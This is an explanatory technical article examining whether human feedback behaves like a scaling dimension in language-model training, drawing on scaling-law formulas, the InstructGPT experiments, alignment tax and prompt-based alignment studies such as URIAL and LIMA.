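# Human Feedback as a Scaling Dimension in Language-Model Training

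## The claim, and what a separate scaling dimension would be

Human feedback in language-model training means the example answers and quality judgements that people supply to make a model's output suit its users. Developers usually improve a model by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training text or computing power. Since 2022 some researchers and forecasters have treated human feedback as a fourth way, arguing that more or better feedback can substitute for a larger model. They rely mainly on an OpenAI experiment in which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) concluded that such training made models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase".

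That comparison keeps the amount of feedback fixed. Calling feedback a scaling dimension is a stronger claim about what happens when developers increase that amount tenfold, and then tenfold again.

### The pretraining formula

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers measure its error as a loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the inputs to training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the size of the dataset or the amount of compute, whichever is the bottleneck. This is why people commonly speak of three scaling axes.

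The form now in standard use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of scale can reduce to zero because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast each one shrinks. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from a figure in the original paper. The original fit was wrong because the optimiser stopped too early. They obtained E = 1.8172, A =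 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With those values, halving the parameter penalty takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes slightly fewer than seven times as many tokens.

Compute does not appear in the formula, because it follows from the other two. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs twice that, so the total is C ≈ 6ND operations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) makes the dependence explicit by substituting for D, which gives, with the constant set to 6:

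L(N, C) = E + A/N^a + B·(6N/C)^b

At a fixed C, a larger N shrinks the middle term and increases the last one, so the loss is lowest at some intermediate size. Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) used about the same compute; the refitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become a rule of thumb, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it is optimal only for training loss at a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. Either way, only two of the three axes are free choices, because the number of parameters and the number of tokens together determine the compute.

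N and D do not determine how much feedback a developer collects, so feedback is at least a candidate for a third free choice. That alone would not make it a scaling dimension. The learning rate (the size of each correction in training) is also a free choice, but it has a best value, and raising it further does harm. Parameters and tokens count as scaling dimensions because adding more has kept helping, at a rate researchers can fit, over several orders of magnitude.

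### How feedback enters training

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's base model GPT-3 in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors.

The researchers first had contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained GPT-3 further on these answers by ordinary next-token prediction. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

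Next came the reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers, most of them written by the fine-tuned model itself, and ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 preference labels, each a judgement that one answer is better than another, so the whole set held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million. The researchers then trained a language model with a modified last layer to return a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Training minimised

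−log σ(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores is therefore an estimate of the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other: a gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy, which starts out as the fine-tuned model, answers fresh prompts; the reward model scores the answers; and an algorithm called PPO shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Because the reward model only approximates the raters, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point:

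r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy assigns to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability the fine-tuned model assigned to it, and β is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can over-optimise, meaning the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

"More feedback" could mean more demonstrations, more preference labels, more careful raters or a longer reinforcement-learning step. Lengthening that step needs no additional people, since its roughly 31,000 prompts carried no human labels. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint scaling law with reinforcement-learning compute as a separate input, but that is a finding about compute, not about human feedback. Below, H is the number of human preference labels.

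### Three readings

A formula that includes H has to predict something other than L, the next-token loss, because the purpose of feedback is not to lower that loss. When Ouyang and colleagues trained on demonstrations, the validation loss showed overfitting after one pass through the data, but human ratings improved with further passes, and they trained for 16. The formula has to predict error as judged by raters, such as a model's shortfall on a fixed set of prompts under fixed judges. It is a large assumption that parameters and text also reduce this error by power laws.

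On the separate-term reading, feedback has its own penalty beside the other two:

Error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + F/H^c

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) writes the pretraining law as a sum of this kind over any number of inputs, and feedback would add one more term. In that term, F is the size of the penalty and c is its rate of decline. If c were 0.3, every tenfold increase in labels would halve the remaining feedback penalty, and this would continue indefinitely.

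The exchange-rate reading treats feedback as a multiplier on parameters:

Error = E + A/(N·H^r)^a + B/D^b

with H counted as a multiple of some starting amount. If r were 0.5, ten times the feedback would be worth about 3.2 times the parameters, for a small model and a large one alike. This is what people seem to have in mind when they say that feedback is "worth" so many times the model size.

These two are easy to confuse, and they conflict. Under the separate-term formula, a given increase in labels lowers the error by the same amount at every model size, but how much a model must grow to match that gain depends heavily on its size. Purely as an illustration, take the refitted pretraining values and suppose that extra feedback lowers the error by 0.05. To gain as much, a model of 1 billion parameters would need to grow to about 1.5 times its size. A model of 100 billion would need to grow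 to about 30 times its size, because so little of its parameter penalty is left to remove. An exchange rate measured at one size is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another.

On the one-time-shift reading, feedback moves the whole curve down and then stops mattering:

Error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b − S·(1 − e^(−H/h))

S is the total gain available, and h sets how quickly the gain grows as labels are added. With three times h labels, a model has 95% of the gain. S may be large. A single shift can improve a model as much as a hundredfold increase in parameters, so the OpenAI result is compatible with all three formulas.

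Some curves fall in between. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model from 600 to 300,000. They had a fixed model draw up to 8,192 answers per prompt and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. The gain in true quality grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That curve has no ceiling, but a developer could fairly say it levels off, because repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, both supplying every label and judging true quality. The paper compared only a few simple growth curves and did not include F/H^c.

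### Tests that tell the readings apart

The experiment has to vary feedback and model size independently, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with parameters and tokens. Comparing a small aligned model (one fine-tuned on human demonstrations or preferences) with a large base model changes both at once, so it can't show how performance depends on each. RLHF also involves two models, the policy and the reward model, so the experiment must specify which one's size it varies. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gained less when the reward model stayed the same. That counts against a stable exchange rate between feedback and model size, at least when a developer enlarges only the policy.

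The amount of feedback must also vary over several orders of magnitude, because almost any smooth curve fits a short range. Even with a 500-fold range, Aouad and colleagues could barely separate their square-root-of-log curve from a plain logarithm for their smallest reward model, because the two explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. They could rule out straight-line growth in the number of labels, which explained 57%. The same problem arises with the accepted inputs. On one synthetic dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits, both within 1% of the best achievable, that gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed 74.6-fold when extended to 300 times the training range.

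A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence. The gain from feedback also has to be predictable, so researchers should fit the curve on small amounts of feedback, forecast the result for a much larger amount, and check the forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) applies this test to pretraining and finds that the standard formula's forecasts worsen as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. A feedback term should be held to the same standard as the terms already in the formula, but not a higher one.

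Gains from human feedback may also level off early. Hou and colleagues saw large gains early in policy training but only marginal ones from additional data, even while the reward model's scores kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies two bottlenecks that could produce this pattern: policies that exploit flaws in the reward signal and answers that grow less diverse. Both results favour the one-time shift, though Hou and colleagues concentrated on reasoning tasks and mixed human preferences with labels for correct answers, so their study does not isolate the effect of human feedback. The ceiling may also reflect the training method more than the labels, since reward models in the same experiments kept improving with more data when they were used to pick the best of several answers.

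All the models must be evaluated on the same prompts by the same judges. The choice of measure can also create a ceiling. A win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already wins 95% of the time has little room to show improvement. Comparing log-odds or using a stronger opponent avoids mistaking this limit of the measure for a limit on the effect of human feedback.

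### Whether labels are just more data

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that H is a small, expensive and unusually relevant part of D, which leaves nothing new to measure. On this view, preference labels are information that a model learns from, and the formula already has a term for data. It is also well known that a little well-chosen data improves a model more than a lot of ordinary data. Training on legal documents makes a model better at law, for example, but nobody concludes that legal documents are a dimension of scale.

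The objection is mostly right for demonstrations, which are text that the model learns from by the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. Preference labels are harder to count as part of D. A label is a judgement of what the model itself wrote, including bad answers that it tends to give and that may appear nowhere in its training text. The judgement also depends on the model's current state. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers collect new comparisons on the latest policy, train a new reward model on them and then train a new policy. Researchers can gather tokens once and use them for any model, but labels on answers that a policy no longer gives are probably less useful to it.

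Labels also draw on a different part of the budget from pretraining tokens. A pretraining token mainly requires compute, while a label requires a person's time to read and compare answers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls collecting good preference data at scale "expensive and time-consuming". Raters are also noisy; Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Training on the feedback takes comparatively little compute. The 175-billion-parameter policy took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. No identity like C ≈ 6ND relates the number of labels to compute, model size or pretraining tokens.

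This justifies giving H its own symbol, but it doesn't establish the shape of the curve, since a distinct kind of input can still stop adding value early. The cost argument also holds only while people do the judging.

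## InstructGPT: 1.3 billion parameters preferred to 175 billion

The claim comes from an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT models of several sizes to test whether feedback could make GPT-3 better at following users' instructions. They did not set out to fit a scaling law, which explains much of what the experiment leaves open.

### Fifteen models and one set of labels

The researchers started from GPT-3 at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all with the same architecture, and compared five versions at each size. Two were the base model, one given only the user's prompt and the other also given a few-shot prefix, a short set of worked examples meant to get it to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. The other three versions were the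 SFT model, trained only on contractors' demonstrations; PPO, trained by reinforcement learning against the reward model; and PPO-ptx, which adds ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement-learning step. In the paper, InstructGPT means PPO-ptx unless otherwise specified.

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, supplied the feedback. The SFT set had 12,725 training prompts, of which the contractors wrote 11,295. The 11,295 figure somewhat overstates their work, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by pairing it with different worked examples. The reward-model set had 33,207 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers, and all 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers. Customers had typed their prompts into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, while using an earlier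 InstructGPT model trained only on demonstrations. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for open-ended writing, such as a story or an email.

The researchers trained policies of every size against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. They found that 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable in training and greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Sharing one reward model also made it easier to see the effect of policy size. "Model size" in the results therefore refers only to the policy, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model learned from a reward model more than four times its size.

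The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors compared each model's answer with that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, chosen as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Their instructions put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the models were tested against a somewhat different standard from the one they were trained on.

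Impressions of OpenAI's public models from that period are poor evidence about the experiment. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the models, states in a footnote that the deployed versions used the same feedback data but a slightly different training method. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the public models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were not trained with the reinforcement learning that the paper describes.

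### What the raters preferred

Base GPT-3 did worst against the common opponent. The few-shot prefix improved its results, training on demonstrations improved them more, and reinforcement learning on preferences improved them further. PPO and PPO-ptx differed little.

The famous result compares the smallest InstructGPT model with the largest base model. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had a higher win rate against the common opponent than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix. The researchers plotted these win rates without printing the values, and they gave no head-to-head percentage for this pair. The log-odds in the table come from the percentages they gave for comparisons among the 175-billion-parameter models.

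| Opponent of InstructGPT (all 175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT preferred | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% | 0.9 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | 1.3 |

The SFT row comes closest to isolating the effect of preference labels, because both models are the same size and learned from the contractors' demonstrations. The comparison with plain GPT-3 combines the effects of demonstrations and preferences. It also includes sizable gains that a prompt prefix can produce without any training, which is one reason it may mislead.

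FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. The researchers used them to test whether any fine-tuning on instructions would have done as well. They trained one model on each collection, using 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of demonstrations in the SFT set. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the T0 model won 26.8%. More of the same data would probably not have closed the gap, since the FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. The researchers attributed the result partly to a mismatch of tasks. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. This supports the sceptic's point about demonstrations, that a small amount of well-chosen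 data can beat a much larger amount of ordinary data.

These figures can also be used to test indirect comparisons, in which two models are each compared with a third. If a single quality score for each model determined how often people preferred it, the win rates against the SFT model would imply that InstructGPT beats the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88% of the time. In direct comparisons, it won 78% and 79% of the time, and the differences are well outside the margins of error. Indirect comparisons can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models. They are much less likely to reverse the order, so the small InstructGPT model probably does rank above the large GPT-3, but direct comparisons would be needed to say precisely how many times the parameters human feedback is worth.

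Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The preference also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on these than on prompts written for InstructGPT. Testing on GPT-3 prompts matters because prompts written for an instruction-following model put a base model at a disadvantage.

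### Truthfulness and the alignment tax

Raters' overall preference was the main measure, and InstructGPT's gains on other measures were less consistent. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The chart in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* puts the rate at about 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations alone, and 17% for InstructGPT. Demonstrations produced the whole improvement, and further training on preferences raised the rate, even though raters liked the resulting answers better.

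The gain in truthfulness also depended on model size. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In human evaluations, the PPO models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, which raters preferred to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than the base model of its own size.

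Reinforcement learning made the models worse on some standard tests, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. The policy learns whatever raises its reward on customers' prompts, and that reward does not protect abilities those prompts rarely use. PPO-ptx addresses this by also training the policy to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. Training maximises the same penalised reward as before plus γ times the average of log π(t), the log-probability that the policy assigns to a pretraining text t. The penalty strength β was 0.02. The weight γ was 27.8, which worked well at all three model sizes, and the model saw eight pretraining examples for every answer it wrote. The researchers also tried raising β to hold the policy closer to its starting point, but even at 100 times the default, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did not fully recover the lost scores.

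The table gives scores for prompts that include worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires counting and arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short description. F1 measures overlap with a reference answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | PPO-ptx 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | PPO 175B | PPO-ptx 175B |
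|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Without the pretraining text, the largest model lost about 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. It scored below the 6-billion-parameter PPO model on both, so the loss cancelled the benefit of being 29 times larger. Mixing in pretraining text (PPO-ptx) recovered most of the lost performance and hardly changed raters' preferences. The recovery was less complete when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, the largest PPO-ptx model scored 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3.

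The columns for the small models matter most for the scaling claim. On these four tests, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model scored about the same as the base model of the same size, or a little worse, and far below the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On reading comprehension and translation, the feedback was therefore equivalent to adding almost no parameters. Summarising news articles may be an exception, since the small InstructGPT model scored 0.214 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, and the large base model scored 0.196. But the paper prints identical rows of scores for two summarisation datasets, so at least one row is probably a mistake.

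Standard tests also missed a drawback that users noticed. Leike, Schulman and Wu, who had all worked on InstructGPT, reported in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that some customers found its answers significantly less creative than those of the pretrained models.

### What the feedback cost

Training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. The PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days. Adding the pretraining text doubled the training time in the researchers' experiments, so perhaps half of that compute went towards preserving existing abilities.

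Leike, Schulman and Wu estimated the human feedback at about 20,000 hours. Divided among 40 contractors, that is about 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. Ouyang and colleagues described the total cost of data and computing, including failed experiments, as a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. That is plausible, but they did not publish the contractors' wages or the total paid, so outsiders cannot calculate a price per label.

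From these costs and the preference for the small model, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at the time, spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of task their customers brought. But the experiment doesn't show whether to increase an existing investment in feedback, because it measured the return from the whole first batch of labels rather than the return from the next label. The results gave a developer with no feedback good reason to collect some, but a developer who already had 33,000 ranked prompts could not tell from them whether to collect 33,000 more or spend the money on a larger model.

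### What one amount of feedback can test

The researchers varied model size and training method, but they used either no preference feedback (the SFT models) or the full set (the PPO models). Two amounts are too few to tell whether feedback acts as a separate term or causes a one-time shift.

If feedback multiplies parameters, as the exchange-rate reading holds, each aligned model should match a base model that is larger by some fixed factor. Comparing models at three sizes could have tested this, but measuring the factor requires at least one base model that does as well as an aligned one. Raters found none, since even the largest base model fell short of the smallest InstructGPT model. If base models improve with size, the factor is more than 135 at 1.3 billion parameters, more than 29 at 6 billion, and more than 1 at 175 billion. These results fit a constant factor of 1,000, but they also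 fit a factor of 200 for the smallest model and a million for the largest.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) converts such results into training compute and gives the same kind of bound for each stage of training. It estimates that supervised fine-tuning was equivalent to a more than 30-fold increase in model size, and the preference step to a further increase of more than 130-fold. Both numbers are close to ratios between the model sizes that OpenAI happened to train. If OpenAI had trained aligned models well below 1.3 billion parameters, their results might have overlapped with those of the base models, giving an actual rate rather than a bound.

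The researchers did vary how long the policy trained. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they found no benefit from training past 256,000 answers, and when they doubled that number, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell slightly below GPT-3's. These results suggest a limit on how much a model can gain from longer training on a fixed set of labels and prompts. The researchers left open whether more prompts or a larger model would raise that limit.

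The reward model's accuracy gives some indication of whether more labels would have helped. The model predicted the choices of the contractors it had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors in the team 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. How much the reward model could still have improved depends on how their disagreement was spread across pairs of answers. If all pairs were equally hard to judge, a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual contractor's choice about 84% of the time, 11 points more often than the reward model did. If contractors always agreed on some pairs and were split evenly on the rest, a perfect predictor would score about 73%, leaving almost no room for improvement.

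OpenAI's announcement described the training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts alone. OpenAI's reason was that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. If so, what the base model learned in pretraining limits what feedback can add, much as in the one-time-shift formula. The 2% figure is suggestive, but a small amount of training can still teach a model something new, and the experiment did not test whether more compute and data would have taught it more.

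## Fairer comparisons between aligned and base models

When raters prefer an aligned model to a base model, human feedback is only one possible reason. The base model may have continued the request instead of answering it, or the test may resemble the tasks the aligned model trained on. Raters may also respond more to an answer's style than to its content. Any of these can make feedback seem worth more parameters than it is. OpenAI did not release InstructGPT's training data, so most of the controlled tests use other models.

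### Prompting and sampling

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of an instruction is not always an answer. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote a story. Raters would be right to mark GPT-3 down, but its response reveals little about whether it could write the story. When the researchers asked what a list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, though they note that it answers this question about half the time. They chose the prompts to illustrate such behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it is.

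At 175 billion parameters, the few-shot prefix cut InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 from 1.7 to 0.9 in log-odds, or by about half. A better prefix might have cut it further.

On tasks with a fixed format, the share can be much larger. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compiled 1,616 language tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples, and set aside 119 English tasks for testing. It scored answers from 0 to 100 by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Given the definition and two worked examples, InstructGPT scored 52.1 and GPT-3 scored 45.0, a gap of 7.1 points. *Self-Instruct* (2022) used the same 119 tasks but gave the models only the definition. InstructGPT scored 40.8, and GPT-3, which usually produced irrelevant text, scored more than 33 points lower. If the two results are comparable, adding two worked examples closes about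 four-fifths of the gap. Both papers tested OpenAI's public models, whose versions and training may have differed.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested how well a prompt alone could align a language model. Two of them wrote 14 conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, totaling about 4,600 words, and placed these before every request. Their models, trained at Anthropic, had 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt made the models more accurate at choosing the better of two answers on about 200 test items, and larger models gained more. On programming tests, it lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models.

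This dependence on size matters for the exchange rate because leaving out a good prompt lowers a large base model's performance more than a small one's. In OpenAI's famous comparison, the base model was larger than the aligned model.

Askell and colleagues also built the prompt into the model, a step they called context distillation. A copy of the model learns to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. Training minimises

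D(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt and X is ordinary text. p₀(X|C) is the probability that the original model gives the text after reading the prompt, and p(X) is the probability that the copy gives it with no prompt. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. Simply fine-tuning on the prompt would have a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list does not begin at 64.

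Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, so training can reproduce most of a prompt's effect without preference labels. But the contractors never rated a model without a prompt, because it would probably not have kept to a dialogue format. Their ratings therefore don't measure how much the prompt helped.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) did include an unprompted baseline. Its method, URIAL, adds a 1,011-token prompt before each request, consisting of a general instruction and three example answers, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The study compared base and fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 models on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety on a separate set of harmful requests. People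 who compared pairs of answers agreed with these automated judgements 87.8% of the time.

| Llama 2 model | Helpfulness | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base, request only | 3.05 | 2.90 |
| 7B base with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.33 |
| 7B fine-tuned (chat) | 4.10 | 4.47 |
| 70B base, request only | 3.70 | 3.33 |
| 70B base with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 70B fine-tuned (chat) | 4.50 | 4.67 |

When given only the request, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored below the 7-billion-parameter chat model, much as GPT-3 fell below the small InstructGPT. With URIAL's 671-word prompt, it scored above the chat model on both measures, with the same judges and requests. The researchers had also compressed the base model to 4-bit precision, which probably lowered its scores a little.

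URIAL's prompt still depends on human feedback collected for earlier models. Lin and colleagues modelled the example answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they thought those systems had learned from human preferences, and adapted the general instruction from Llama 2's chat version. But URIAL does suggest that much of what models learn from feedback can fit into a prompt of about a thousand tokens. That is easier to reconcile with feedback producing a one-time shift than with models continuing to improve as more feedback is added.

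The result holds less well for later models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on nine base models from 2023 and 2024, using MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. In every pair, the developer's fine-tuned version had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL. The difference was tiny for Llama 2 70B (7.20 against 7.11) but much larger for Llama 3 70B (8.74 against 6.40) and GPT-4 (8.99 against 6.50).

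Part of that gap comes from URIAL's examples, which contain only one turn each. On the first turn, GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 and the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96, but on the second turn they scored 5.04 and 9.03. Rewriting the examples as two-turn conversations raised the second-turn score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned version's 7.73. Adding more good examples also helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

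On the same test, the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model beat the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, 7.11 to 6.53, so fine-tuning helped less than a tenfold increase in size. In the Llama 3 family, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter base model, 7.86 to 6.40, so fine-tuning helped more than a nearly ninefold increase. The fine-tuned models combine demonstrations, preference training and whatever else the developer added, so the whole difference can't be attributed to human feedback.

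Sampling settings can also distort these comparisons. A model's temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 and with a repetition penalty, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for its fine-tuned version. The base model's score without examples depended heavily on the temperature, while the fine-tuned model did about equally well at every setting. Zhao and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning narrows the model's choices, so even poorly chosen settings produce good text. This is convenient for users, but a developer can get much of the same benefit from a base model by changing a sampling setting.

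### Demonstrations and preferences

InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 reflects training on both demonstrations and preference labels. The SFT model was trained only on the demonstrations, and InstructGPT's lead over it, measured in log-odds, was somewhat more than half its lead over GPT-3. Preference labels therefore account for roughly that share of the total lead. This is only an estimate, because log-odds from different pairs of models do not add up exactly.

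In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how good a model could become with a small number of demonstrations and no preference labels. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They collected 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

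Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA or called the two equal in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. These results are weaker evidence than they look because they count ties in LIMA's favour and because DaVinci003 started from a different base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference labels. Alpaca is a better control, since the researchers trained it from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Raters preferred LIMA, so 1,000 carefully chosen examples worked better than the 52,000 generated ones.

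Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of examples, training a 7-billion-parameter model and using ChatGPT as the judge. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange answers up to 16-fold brought no improvement, but filtering them for quality raised scores by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding a new kind of example also helped. LIMA's 1,000 examples included no dialogues, and adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore seem to stop helping very early, while more variety continues to help. These results don't show whether the same is true of preference labels, because LIMA used none.

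OpenAI's raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to the versions of GPT-3 trained on two ordinary task collections, FLAN and T0. Wang and colleagues obtained a result that seems to contradict this and suggests that such collections are more useful than human feedback. They fine-tuned T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on 757 of their tasks to produce Tk-Instruct. It scored 62.0 on the 119 test tasks, almost 10 points more than InstructGPT, which has 16 times as many parameters.

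The two tests measure different things. Most of the tasks that Wang and colleagues collected call for short answers, and ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer matches the reference. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, which has no single reference answer. Each model won on the kind of work it was trained for. The original T0 model's score shows how sensitive these tests are. T0 was also built on an 11-billion-parameter T5 and trained on tasks from public collections, but it scored only 32.3 on Wang and colleagues' test, barely above the 30.2 of T5 without instruction training. Wang and colleagues suspected that their prompts were written too differently from those in T0's training data.

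The increase in parameters needed to match the benefit of feedback therefore depends on the test as well as on the size of the model. Feedback may improve email writing more than a hundredfold increase in parameters would, but not improve sentence classification at all. An average over the two tasks would depend on how many examples of each a researcher included.

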